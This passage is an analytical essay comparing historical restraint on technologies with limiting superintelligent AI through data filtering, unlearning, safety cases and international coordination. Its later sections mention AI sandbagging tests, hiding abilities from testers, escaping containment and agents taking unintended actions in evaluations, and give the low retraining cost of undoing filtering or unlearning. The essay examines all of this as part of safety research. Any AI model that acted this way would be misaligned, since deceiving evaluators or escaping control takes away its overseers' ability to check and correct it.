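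The norm may soon be harder to maintain, because one of the two reasons for waiting will no longer apply if editing becomes safe. Base editing changes a single letter of DNA without cutting through both strands, which makes it more precise than the tool He used. In 2025 doctors used it to treat a baby with a potentially fatal genetic disorder. The Irish Times' *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (2026) reports that the technique may make engineered embryos possible. Dieter Egli's team at Columbia University has used it on human embryos, and so has Kathy Niakan's at Cambridge, which switched off the gene NANOG to study early development and grew the embryos for only about a week. Wang (2026), in a Chinese report on the Cambridge experiment, quotes the sociologist Joy Zhang, who complains that the world still has no common standard for which kinds of embryo editing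 to allow.

### Blinding lasers and biological weapons

By the early 1990s several armies were developing lasers that could permanently blind soldiers at a distance. A Chinese company offered one for sale at arms fairs in 1995. Sweden and the International Committee of the Red Cross had campaigned for a ban since the 1980s, and in October 1995 a conference in Vienna adopted one as a protocol to a treaty on inhumane weapons. The United States dropped its opposition to a ban that year and cancelled a rifle-mounted laser it was about to produce. More than 100 countries have joined the protocol, and no army is known to have used such weapons widely.

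The ban covers only lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. Armies kept the lasers they valued most, which measure distances and guide bombs, and could still use lasers to dazzle people temporarily or damage cameras. The protocol has no inspectors, but a country that used the banned weapons on a large scale would leave thousands of blinded soldiers as evidence. Armies gave up very little, since they had plenty of other ways to disable an enemy. The ban is therefore a success but a weak precedent for giving up something a country badly wants.

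Biological weapons offered additional military power, but President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969 after a review found that the weapons were unpredictable and that nuclear weapons already deterred attacks. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It was the first treaty to ban a whole class of weapons, but it had no inspection system.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. From the early 1970s Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug enterprise, helped to develop anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people downwind. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and many outside experts found this plausible for years.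 The defector Vladimir Pasechnik revealed the scale of the programme to Britain in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak.

Checking compliance is hard because the convention permits work on dangerous microbes for medicine and defence. A fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, so an inspector would have to judge what the staff intended. A uranium enrichment plant is much easier to recognise.

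Even so, the convention did some good. No country now openly defends having biological weapons, and most never tried to make them. The convention also allowed vaccine research to continue, so it did little harm to medicine. But for almost two decades it restrained the countries that obeyed it while the Soviet Union built the largest biological arsenal in history.

### Germany's nuclear phase-out

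Economists can rarely measure the cost of a weapons ban, because nobody knows what an unused weapon would have been worth. They can more easily estimate the cost of giving up a source of electricity. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan in March 2011, Germany shut eight of its 17 reactors almost at once and set dates for closing the rest. The last three closed in April 2023.

The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated the effects in a 2019 working paper. They used hourly power plant records to train a model that predicts how much each plant would produce under given conditions, then ran it with and without the closed reactors. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. The economists estimated that the extra pollution people breathed caused about 1,100 deaths a year, and put the total cost at $12 billion a year, more than 70% of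 it from those deaths.

The $12 billion figure depends heavily on the value placed on a life. Deaths account for 70 per cent of it, or $8.4 billion, which is about $7.6 million per death. Air pollution mostly kills older people, so counting lost years instead of deaths would give a smaller total. In the version they published in 2022, the economists put the cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year.

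Defenders of the phase-out, such as the German economist Claudia Kemfert, argue that nuclear power gets in the way of wind and solar. In the model, Germany builds the same amount of renewable energy with or without the phase-out. If the phase-out increased public support for wind and solar, and Germany built more of them as a result, it prevented some deaths that the model leaves out. The phase-out also removed a small risk of a terrible accident, and the average harm from such rare events is hard to estimate.

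That risk would have to be surprisingly large to change the result. The World Health Organization has estimated that Chernobyl will eventually cause about 4,000 deaths among the people most exposed, and perhaps 9,000 in a wider area. At 1,100 deaths a year, the closures would prevent as many deaths as they cause only if the reactors would otherwise have caused a Chernobyl every four to eight years. Counting evacuated land would strengthen the case for closing them, but probably not enough to change the result. On this evidence, the phase-out did more harm than it prevented, and Germany could have kept its benefits with less harm by closing coal plants first.

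According to AI Impacts, holding nuclear power back also made new plants harder to justify. Technologies usually get cheaper as people build more of them, and reactors did until about 1970. When regulation and protests reduced the number of new plants, engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply and safely.

### Golden Rice

Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills young children, mostly in poor countries. In 2000 Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer announced Golden Rice, genetically modified to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Campaigners such as Greenpeace opposed it, and farmers did not grow it commercially anywhere until the Philippines approved it in 2021. A Philippine appeals court stopped commercial growing in April 2024.

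The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that India had lost about 1.4 million life-years to the delay over the previous decade. They treated approval as a decision that a government can postpone while it waits for more information. Given the expected health benefits, they calculated that waiting would look sensible only if the costs of approval seemed to be at least $199 million a year. They took this figure as a measure of the opposition's influence, and counted the health benefits that India went without as the resulting loss.

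This method works only if India had a finished crop to approve, which is doubtful. The 2000 version of the rice contained very little beta-carotene, and a version with up to 23 times as much appeared only in 2005. Breeders then had to cross it into local varieties. When Indian researchers tried this with Swarna, one of the country's most popular rices, they got stunted plants with poor yields, because the inserted genes had disrupted one of the plant's own genes. Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover, who studied the project in the Philippines, blame the delay more on such breeding problems than on activists.

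The health benefits are uncertain too. In 2006 Alexander Stein and colleagues estimated that Golden Rice could remove between about 9% and 59% of the disease burden from vitamin A deficiency in India, depending mainly on how many people ate it and how much of the vitamin survived storage and cooking. Vitamin capsules, fortified food and better diets also reduce the deficiency. The opposition still did harm, because strict rules on genetically modified crops made field trials slower and more expensive, which probably prolonged the breeding problems. But the 1.4 million life-years are the total loss from not having the rice, and opponents caused only part of it.

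### Thalidomide

In September 1960 the American company Richardson-Merrell asked the FDA to approve thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The application went to Frances Kelsey, who had just joined the agency. The law then let a company start selling a drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Kelsey found the evidence of safety poor and kept declaring the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. She then read a letter in a British medical journal about nerve damage in patients who took thalidomide, and asked what the drug might do to a fetus.

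The company complained to her superiors, but she was still withholding approval in November 1961, when doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to babies born with missing or shortened limbs. About 10,000 such children were born worldwide. The FDA confirmed 17 in the United States. Some of their mothers had taken free samples, which the company had given to more than 1,000 doctors.

The delay may have prevented about 2,000 affected births in the United States. Britain had about that many in roughly three and a half years of sales. The United States had about three and a half times as many people, and the drug could have been on sale there for about a year before the warning, so the British rate would give a similar total. The real number could have been lower, since sales take time to grow, or higher if American doctors had been slow to react. Because of the delay, Americans had to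 use other sedatives for about a year.

Kelsey did not know that thalidomide harmed fetuses when she insisted on evidence before allowing a sale that would have been hard to undo. The same policy would have delayed a good drug by just as long. Congress responded in 1962 by requiring companies to prove that drugs work, not only that they are safe. The economist Sam Peltzman later estimated that this law cut the number of new drugs by more than half and that patients lost more than they gained. Critics replied that many of the missing drugs would have been useless, and that the number of new drugs was falling in other countries as well.

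President Kennedy gave Frances Kelsey a medal for refusing to approve thalidomide. Regulators get no medals for approving a drug in time to save patients, and few of those patients' families ever know what a year's delay would have done. AI Impacts argues that this makes regulators too cautious, because they are blamed for bad approvals but not for bad refusals. The thalidomide families knew what had harmed their children, but nobody can identify the 1,100 Germans who supposedly die each year from the extra coal smoke caused by closing nuclear plants.

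### How does superintelligent AI compare?

The table compares these cases on five features that might affect whether restraint works and what it costs. The entries are judgements, and seven hand-picked cases are too few to show how much each feature matters.

| Case | Can people separate benefit from harm? | Are there substitutes? | How many actors? | Can others check compliance? | Is the harm visible? |
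|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Mostly, through containment | For insulin, yes; for growth hormone, only a risky one | Many laboratories, but few funders | Partly, through funders | No; it was feared but never appeared |
| Germline editing | Yes; research can stop before pregnancy | Embryo testing, for most couples | Many laboratories and clinics | Poorly | Partly; some harm could take decades to appear |
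| Blinding lasers | Yes; other military lasers stay legal | Yes, many other weapons | A few armies | Use, yes; stockpiles, poorly | Yes |
| Biological weapons | By purpose, but not by equipment | Yes, for nuclear powers | A few large programmes | Poorly | Yes, but governments can hide the cause |
| German nuclear power | Partly, through safer operation | Coal at once, renewables later | One government and a few power companies | Easily | Accidents, yes; deaths from coal, no |
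| Golden Rice | Mostly, through testing | Capsules and better diets | A few breeders and regulators | Fairly easily | Feared harm, no; deficiency, yes |
| Thalidomide | Partly; doctors now use it for leprosy and some cancers | Other sedatives | One company and one regulator | Sales, yes; free samples, poorly | Only after the births |
| Superintelligent AI | Only for some uses | Narrow AI, for some uses | A few leading developers, probably more later | Large computing sites, perhaps; research, poorly | Small failures, yes; the worst harm, perhaps only too late |

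In several of these cases, people could separate the banned use from permitted ones because the ban applied to an identifiable object or act, such as a laser built to blind or a pregnancy. Superintelligent AI offers no equally clear distinction. It looks more like the fermenter, which can serve both permitted and banned purposes.

Substitutes explain much of why societies lost little by holding technologies back. For example, parents lose little from being unable to have embryos edited if they can have them tested. Specialised AI could be a similar substitute in breast screening and some drug discovery, but there is no obvious substitute for a superintelligence on problems that only it could solve. A government that expects superintelligence to give it a decisive military advantage would also see no substitute for having its own.

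The small number of leading developers is encouraging, and so is their dependence on specialised chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) bases its proposed monitoring on the fact that only a few factories can make those chips. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that governments gather large clusters of chips into monitored data centres and restrict research that could undermine the limits. Research would be much harder to monitor than chips, because a better algorithm is an idea that somebody can write down or keep secret. AI Impacts adds that a data centre training a dangerous system may look much like one updating a search engine, whereas a half-built nuclear reactor is unmistakable.

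Maas names two other differences between AI and many abandoned projects. Those projects would have taken years to earn any money, and often a single institution controlled them. AI companies earn money from each improvement, and several of them compete, so no single decision would stop the work. Berg's point about Asilomar applies here too, since those scientists acted before their field had an industry to protect.

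Superintelligent AI may differ most from earlier technologies in what happens when restraint fails once. He Jiankui's experiment affected a few children, and the Sverdlovsk leak killed at least 66 people. Both were serious breaches, but the world could withstand them and respond. AI Impacts notes that the risk from most earlier technologies grew with the amount people built, so a rule that prevented 95% of the building removed most of the danger. If a single superintelligent system could cause a global disaster, a rule that stopped 19 developers out of 20 might do little more than delay it. A superintelligent system might also look for ways to escape containment, which microbes in a P4 laboratory don't do.

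## Can limits be built into a system so that they hold?

The rules that followed Asilomar relied on sealed laboratories and, for riskier experiments, also required weakened bacteria. The best-known strain had several defects, so no single mutation could restore it, and researchers could check how weak it was by counting the survivors.

A limit built into an AI system has to meet similar demands. Suppose the hospitals want a system that knows tumour biology but cannot help anyone make a dangerous virus. The system has to lack that ability entirely, because a model that has it but refuses to use it, as today's safeguarded models do, might use it in another situation. The system also has to remain unable to help after someone retrains it or connects it to a search engine. The developers need a way to verify both conditions.

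### Can one program check another for harm?

The ideal check would be a program that could tell whether any other program would harm people. Alfonseca and colleagues, whose paper appeared in a journal in 2021, ruled this out by starting from the halting problem. In the 1930s Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed independently that no general procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. The new proof goes as follows:

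1. Suppose a harm checker exists and always gives the right answer in a finite time.
2. Take any program T. Write a second program that first runs T in isolation, where it can't hurt anyone, and then does something harmful.
3. The second program reaches its harmful step only if T stops, so it is harmful exactly when T stops.
4. The checker's verdict on the second program therefore reveals whether T stops.
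5. This would work for every T, so the checker would solve the halting problem. Since that is impossible, the checker can't exist.

Such a checker would be implausibly powerful. Before November 2026, someone could have written a program that searched for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis and did something harmful if it found one. If the checker correctly classified that program as safe, the hypothesis would be true.

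The theorem rules out a checker that never makes a mistake in either direction. A more cautious checker could reject every program it can't prove safe. It would turn away many harmless programs, but it would never approve a harmful one. Engineers already use such proofs, in a method called formal verification, for software that schedules trains. Alfonseca and colleagues reply that these methods work only for very restricted programs and inputs, whereas a superintelligence meant to deal with epidemics or climate change would have to take in the state of the whole world.

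That is a good objection to verifying the entire system, but developers could still verify a small part of it. With a low-bandwidth oracle, for instance, they might prove that the program that relays its answers never sends more than 5 bits, whatever the oracle computes. They would still have to judge whether a 5-bit answer could do harm, which depends on what people do with it.

Even tiny programs can be hard to analyse. Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of "busy beavers", programs that leave as many marks as possible on a tape before they stop. No general method can identify them. When the paper first appeared in 2016, nobody had managed to analyse about 40 of the programs with only five internal states. An online group settled the five-state case in 2024 with a computer-checked proof, so a problem with no general solution can still be solved in particular cases. But one six-state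 program runs for more than 10^36,534 steps before stopping, and a leading AI model has billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour. In practice, the size and opacity of real models are a bigger obstacle than the theorem.

### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

Developers who can't prove that a model is harmless can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of it. A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict an enormous collection of text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of removing text related to biological weapons before pretraining. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

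The filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of specialist vocabulary, which were fewer than 10% of the total. The strictest version discarded every flagged document. A gentler version, used for the last stage of training, kept those that a small classifier judged harmless, which cut the share removed at that stage from about 9% to 5%. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

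O'Brien and colleagues then tested the models on harmless biology questions to which correct answers suggest knowledge relevant to weapons. The original multiple-choice test was a poor measure, because always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They dropped the questions that other models could guess from the answers alone. They also scored each answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives, and on this version the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

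The filtered models also resisted retraining on the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. Retraining on ordinary encyclopedia articles did not bring the knowledge back in the filtered models, but it quickly weakened the suppression in the others. The hospitals might therefore remove a safeguard by accident if they retrain a model on their own records.

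Ten thousand steps is still not much. A later paper, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), estimates that the computing for such a run would cost less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues think suitable data would be harder to obtain, since the research datasets and tests they drew on cost more than $200,000 to produce. For someone without the data or the expertise, the limit would be much harder to overcome than the price of computing suggests.

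Even durable filtering doesn't stop a model from understanding and using facts it is later given. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology papers and gave the models the relevant summary with each question. The filtered models answered well, so a limit on knowledge has to come with a limit on what the system can look up. This weakness could also help the hospitals, because a developer could connect a filtered model to a restricted library only for vetted researchers.

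### How much neighbouring knowledge is lost?

One of the six topics in the biology test was research on viral vectors, the modified viruses used in some experimental cancer treatments. A filter that worked perfectly on this test could therefore remove something the hospitals need, and tests of law or physics would not show the loss.

Later experiments used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove it while preserving closely related biology. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Removing whole documents was equivalent to dividing the computation by only about 30. The model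 trained without the medical words and phrases scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. It was slightly worse than an unfiltered model at biology and no worse at other subjects.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further by suppressing medical knowledge during training. After every 50 ordinary steps on filtered text, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting a sample of the removed documents. They compared this method with others, including unlearning, which trains a finished model to lose chosen knowledge.

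The table gives their results for models with about a billion parameters. The damage figures show, on a logarithmic scale, how much less probability each model assigned to the correct answers than the unfiltered model, which was trained on everything. The last column shows how much retraining each model needed to predict medical papers as well as the unfiltered model did.

| Method | Damage to medicine | Damage to biology | Damage to other subjects | Retraining needed (filtering documents = 1) |
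|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 1 |
| Filtering words and phrases | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.12 | 2.2 |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.16 | 1.5 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 4.09 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 20.4 |

Every method damaged the model's knowledge of biology as well as medicine. The damage to biology was about a third as large as the damage to medicine with either kind of filtering, a quarter with unlearning, and a seventh with suppression. Better methods can evidently preserve more useful knowledge for the same protection. But the "20.4 times" figure is less impressive in absolute terms, because undoing the suppression took about 2 million tokens of medical text, or roughly 0.01% of the amount used to train the model.

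Results from specialised models are similar. Protein models learn from the amino-acid sequences of proteins, and biologists use them to predict what a mutation will do. Maiwald and colleagues trained such models with and without viral proteins. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, those trained without viral proteins improved 99% as much as the others at predicting the effects of mutations in non-viral proteins, but only 36% as much for viral proteins (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%). Filtering therefore limited the models selectively, though the loss was clear for only one family of viruses. Retraining on the removed proteins restored the lost performance for about $80 of computing, even in the largest model.

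A developer may be able to give an ability to some users and withhold it from others. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland et al., 2026) describes a way to direct what a model learns from each sensitive subject into a separate module, so that one training run produces versions with and without each ability. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, the versions without an ability closely matched models trained on data with that subject filtered out. Hospitals, for example, could receive a model with the virology module while the public received one without it. The developer would still have to guard the module, because any copy that includes it has the ability.

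### Removing knowledge after training

Unlearning is attractive because a developer can apply it to a model that already exists. The method in the table scrambles the model's internal activity when it processes text about the unwanted subject, and is designed to leave other activity unchanged. It reduced the model's medical performance the most of the four methods, yet the model regained its medical knowledge nearly as fast as a model that had only undergone document filtering. A developer who looked only at test scores would have picked unlearning as the safest method.

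This is probably because the knowledge was still there. Jain and colleagues, quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, concluded in 2023 that retraining a finished model usually adds a thin "wrapper" over its abilities and rarely changes the abilities themselves. Rathi and Radford's experiments also support this explanation. Their largest unlearned model needed only one-thirteenth as much retraining to recover as the model filtered word by word.

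As of mid-2026, careful filtering was the safeguard hardest to remove from a published model, while the best unlearning methods generally withstood only a few hundred steps of determined retraining. Unlearning can still be worthwhile for a model that stays on the developer's computers, where outsiders can't retrain it freely. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering and a related suppression method compensated for some of each other's weaknesses, though no combination they tested withstood every attack.

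Researchers do not yet know which abilities filtering can remove. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists hacking as a difficult case, since attackers and defenders use much of the same knowledge. Another open question in the paper is whether a model could learn something dangerous from data that passes every filter. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in few documents, and fails for general tendencies. In other researchers' experiments, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to push into producing it.

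This is a serious problem for limiting a superintelligence. The abilities that worry Bostrom include long-range planning and manipulating people, and neither is learned only from a small set of documents. To keep a model from knowing anything about manipulation, a developer would have to remove a great deal of history, fiction and ordinary conversation, and the resulting system might be unable to explain a diagnosis tactfully.

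### Arguing that an ability is missing

Builders of aircraft and nuclear plants write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. AI developers have begun to write them too. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, divide a safety case into claims, evidence, and the arguments that connect them. In an inability case, the main claim is that the system can't do the harmful thing at all. For the hospitals' system, it might look like this:

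- **Claim:** the system can't give a trained biologist significant help in making a dangerous virus.
- **Argument:** a biologist would need help with at least one task on a certain list. The system fails at every task on the list, even when skilled testers try to get the best out of it, and hospital staff will have no tools that the testers lacked.
- **Evidence:** the experts' reasons for choosing those tasks, the test results, a record of the testers' efforts, and the hospitals' access rules.

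The case fails if any of these steps is wrong. The experts might have left out a task, or the hospitals might later give the system a new database. Lee and colleagues add that many organisations rely on a model owned by another company, which may change it without notice. An aircraft engineer can usually say what each component does and how it will respond. AI developers, by contrast, only discover what a model can do after training it, so they have less reason to think their list of tests is complete.

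Repeated failure is also weaker evidence of inability than it seems. A model that succeeds at a task once in 100 attempts on average has about a 1-in-20 chance of failing 300 times in a row. Testers who saw 300 failures could not confidently rule out that success rate, yet someone who made 1,000 attempts with such a model would almost certainly succeed at least once. Tests can also overstate ability, as when a model gets credit for knowledge by choosing the longest answer.

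Testers can get stronger evidence of whether a model lacks an ability by retraining a copy of it on the task. If the ability comes back after a few training steps, it was probably there all along. O'Brien and colleagues note that several researchers regard a model's resistance to many kinds of tampering as good evidence that it really lacks an ability. If they are right, making limits durable would also help verify that an ability is missing, even in a model that outsiders can never retrain. But the ability might still return after more retraining than anyone tried.

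Test results are also harder to interpret because models increasingly recognise tests. The testing organisation Apollo Research found that Anthropic's Claude 4.6 often said it seemed to be in a test, and concluded that Apollo's evaluations could not provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment. If a model fails a virology test without suspecting that it is being tested, the obvious explanation is that it can't do the task. But a model that suspected a test might have failed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

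Apollo's finding doesn't show that Claude failed any test on purpose, and alignment evaluations examine how a model behaves rather than what it is able to do. It also matters how often the model suspects a test during real work. If it does so just as often as during tests, it can learn almost nothing from its suspicion about which situation it is in, but if it rarely does, it could behave quite differently for testers and customers. Developers can make tests more realistic, or use a second AI to check the model's reasoning for signs of deliberate failure. But the British government's AI Security Institute (2026) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

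Testing dangerous abilities also requires containment, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), which reports that in several evaluations that year AI agents took actions their operators had not intended.

### Do limits weaken as systems improve?

So far, filtering has become more effective as models have grown. Rathi and Radford found this for medicine, and Maiwald and colleagues found it for viral proteins, where unfiltered models improved faster with size than filtered ones. But the largest of these models had 3 billion parameters, and none could do original research. A superintelligence might work out the missing facts from the biology it still had. Human scientists discovered those facts, and a system able to find a drug target that everyone had missed could probably rediscover many of them. To prevent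 that, developers would have to remove more of the surrounding biology, which the cancer search needs.

Keeping an ability out of a system would also become harder, because more capable systems need fewer examples to learn something new. The evidence from small models is mixed. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, larger models needed less retraining in proportion to their original training, but in the protein models that proportion rose with size. Neither experiment included a system that could look for the missing information on its own. A superintelligence might need only a few papers from a library, or none if it had access to a laboratory.

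Superintelligence may weaken verification most. Testers can write virology questions for today's models because experts know the answers. They would struggle to list the ways a system far cleverer than they are could be dangerous, or to recognise a dangerous answer that no human had thought of. Such a system would also be more likely to tell a test from real work. Developers could use other AI systems as testers, but they would have to verify those systems too.

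Supporters of built-in limits can reply that a limit only has to hold until researchers find better methods, perhaps with help from the limited system itself. In one version of Bostrom's two-phase model, the best pause before launch was only 1.3 years, so a limit that kept a system safe to study for that long would have achieved most of its purpose. Even a filter that somebody could eventually undo might last long enough.

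The case for temporary limits is stronger for a model that stays on its developer's computers, because the developer can add new limits or switch the model off when the old ones begin to fail. A developer who publishes a model can't recall the copies, so its limits have to hold for as long as anyone might want to remove them. A temporary limit is useful only if people can tell when it is about to stop working. If a system learned to hide an ability before its testers could detect that it was doing so, the developers might go on trusting the limit after it had failed.

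## Can limits hold among competing companies and states?

A limit that holds on one company's system does not restrict the systems other companies build. Suppose the developer of the hospitals' cancer system sees a warning sign and stops work on more capable models. If its nearest rival is three months behind, worries less about the danger, and carries on, the same danger arrives three months later.

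Leads in AI appear to be short. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimates that the leading American laboratories are usually only a few months apart and that China is seldom more than six to twelve months behind them. The forum writer CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects that Anthropic would have less than a month to spare. These leads are shorter than the 1.3-year pause recommended under one of Bostrom's timing models.

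### Stopping alone

In a 2026 essay on capability restraint, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, separates individual restraint from collective restraint. A single company can "burn a lead", meaning slow down while it is still ahead, or it can drop out of the race and let others pass. It can do either without other companies' agreement or an authority strong enough to control them. But a lead runs out, and racing to build one leaves everyone less time. A company that drops out can still publish safety research, but the remaining companies continue to create the danger.

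Bloggers argued about this in late 2026, after Scott Alexander criticised a strategy he called SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that Alexander would prefer a worldwide pause but doubts it will happen, so he wants the more careful companies to stay ahead and use their lead to work on safety at the last moment. Mowshowitz agrees that the world needs a plan in case a global pause fails, but thinks that racing uses up valuable time and that staff who resign and explain why help bring about a pause.

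In *Contra Scott on SURA*, the programmer Vitalik Buterin (2026) objects that staying ahead is the plan of anyone who thinks they are the good guys. If every developer that considers itself the most careful follows that plan, they all race. The objection is strong because a company can't easily show its rivals that its confidence is better founded than theirs.

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes an intermediate option in which one company would announce that it had stopped training more capable models, move the staff who did that work to safety and products, and resume if nobody followed. The company would risk a few months of its lead to find out whether others were willing to stop. Irving admits that deciding whether to resume would be awkward, since the company would have only ambiguous evidence of whether its rivals had really stopped.

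### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other side does. Both therefore defect, although both would have preferred to cooperate. People often describe the AI race this way. Carlsmith tests the description with an example of two countries, here called A and B, as A's leaders see it:

- If A alone rushes to build a superintelligence, there is a 50% chance of human extinction and a 50% chance of a world led by A.
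- If B builds it first, there is a 60% chance of extinction and a 40% chance of a world led by B.
- If neither rushes, the chance of extinction is 10%, and otherwise the two countries end up with something between those two worlds.

To compare these outcomes, A's leaders have to put values on them. Suppose they score extinction as 0, a world led by A as 100, a world led by B as 40, and the outcome in between as 70. Assume also that if both countries rush, each is equally likely to finish first. A's expected scores are then as follows.

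| | B goes slowly | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A goes slowly | 0.9 × 70 = 63 | 0.4 × 40 = 16 |
| A rushes | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | (50 + 16) ÷ 2 = 33 |

A does better by rushing if B rushes (33 versus 16) and by going slowly if B goes slowly (63 versus 50). If B's leaders see their own choice the same way, neither country gains by breaking a mutual slowdown. Mutual rushing is also stable, though worse for both. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone.

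With these scores, A should go slowly if it is at least 57% sure that B will. Imperfect inspections can therefore still help a lot, because they only have to make each side sure enough that the other will go slowly. Carlsmith adds that pessimism about a rival can be self-fulfilling.

The result depends on what A's leaders think of a world led by B. If they score it 0, the same as extinction, the outcome in between is worth 50 and mutual restraint only 45. Rushing alone is still worth 50, so the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Restraint is stable only if they give B's world a score above about 11. American fears of permanent Chinese dominance, or Chinese fears of permanent American dominance, can therefore undo an agreement even when both governments take the risk of extinction seriously.

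*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, uses a different model, in which a mutual pause leaves the world as it is. Let *W* be the gain from winning, *D* the loss from extinction, and *p* the chance that the winner loses control. Racing alone is worth (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*, and pausing together is worth nothing. Pausing is therefore stable when

*p* > *W* ÷ (*W* + *D*).

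If extinction is nine times as bad as winning is good, a risk above 10% is enough to favor a pause. The formula leaves out how much a country would hate to lose, because in this model a pause never leads to a world that the rival partly controls. An agreement that freezes everyone in place may therefore be easier to keep than one that decides who will lead later.

Sceptics quoted in the post doubt that countries could trust each other enough to keep an agreement. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a country could break out of one too easily. Hunter Ash, another critic, points out that a country hit by nuclear weapons can fire back, whereas a country that loses the race to a superintelligence has no time to build its own. These are good reasons to want strong inspections, but they don't make the race a prisoner's dilemma. Carlsmith raises the harder problem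 of a government that thinks the danger is imaginary. Such a government will rush whatever others do and won't want an agreement.

### Who would hold the brakes?

Limits are easier to enforce among companies inside one country, because a government already exists to do it. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any. An AI regulator could similarly review each company's safety case, keep its secrets, and allow or forbid its next step, while the companies continued to compete.

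Carlsmith sees no neutral body that could do this between rival countries. If the United States had to show its methods to international inspectors to get permission to train a new model, any inspector secretly working for China would leak them. The leak would also help hidden projects, so inspections meant to make a pause safe could shorten it.

The countries could instead share all their methods, but the leader would give up its lead. They could merge their work into one international project, much as the Baruch Plan would have put dangerous atomic plants under one authority. Or one country could become powerful enough to impose the rules on everybody else. The last two options would give a few people control over the world's most powerful AI, which is Carlsmith's main worry about restraint. He suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies, publishing what they do, and giving their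 powers an expiry date. Racing without restraint wouldn't avoid the problem, because a race could also end with one company or government in control.

### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold is a legal or agreed limit based on the amount of computation used to train a model. Regulators like it because they can count computation before anyone knows what the model can do. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, training a model that needs 10^25 operations would keep 10,000 such chips busy for about 29 days, which is hard to do without a large facility. The most advanced chips also depend on a few suppliers, such as the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and the Dutch toolmaker ASML.

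But computation is only a proxy for ability, and better training methods get more ability out of the same computation. Carlsmith relies on a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every 8 months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months). At that rate, a model that once needed 10^25 operations to train would need about 1.25 × 10^24 after two years, or three halvings, and a threshold fixed at 10^25 would no longer cover it. To keep the same level of ability off limits, regulators would have to halve the threshold about every 8 months.

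The same arithmetic shows how long a pause could last if somebody evaded it. If the leader stops, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computation can catch up once the computation needed to match the leader has halved log₂ 10, or about 3.3, times.

| Share of the leader's computation | Halving every 5 months | Every 8 months | Every 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 years | 2.2 years | 3.9 years |
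| 1% | 2.8 years | 4.4 years | 7.8 years |

Progress may now be faster than this estimate, because AI systems do more of the research. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's help with research. If the halving time also fell to 4 months, the developer with a tenth of the computation would catch up in 13 months, though METR's estimate does not measure training efficiency. A pause could slow progress, since researchers need many chips to test new methods. Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition could hold dangerous systems back for at least a few years by controlling computation, but probably not for decades.

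These figures cover only training. The price of running a finished model also falls, partly because of cheaper chips and smaller models, but that price is a poor guide to how quickly a training threshold becomes outdated. Cheaper running also creates a separate problem, because people can afford to run more copies of a model, or let each copy think for longer, and get better results without any training that the threshold would count.

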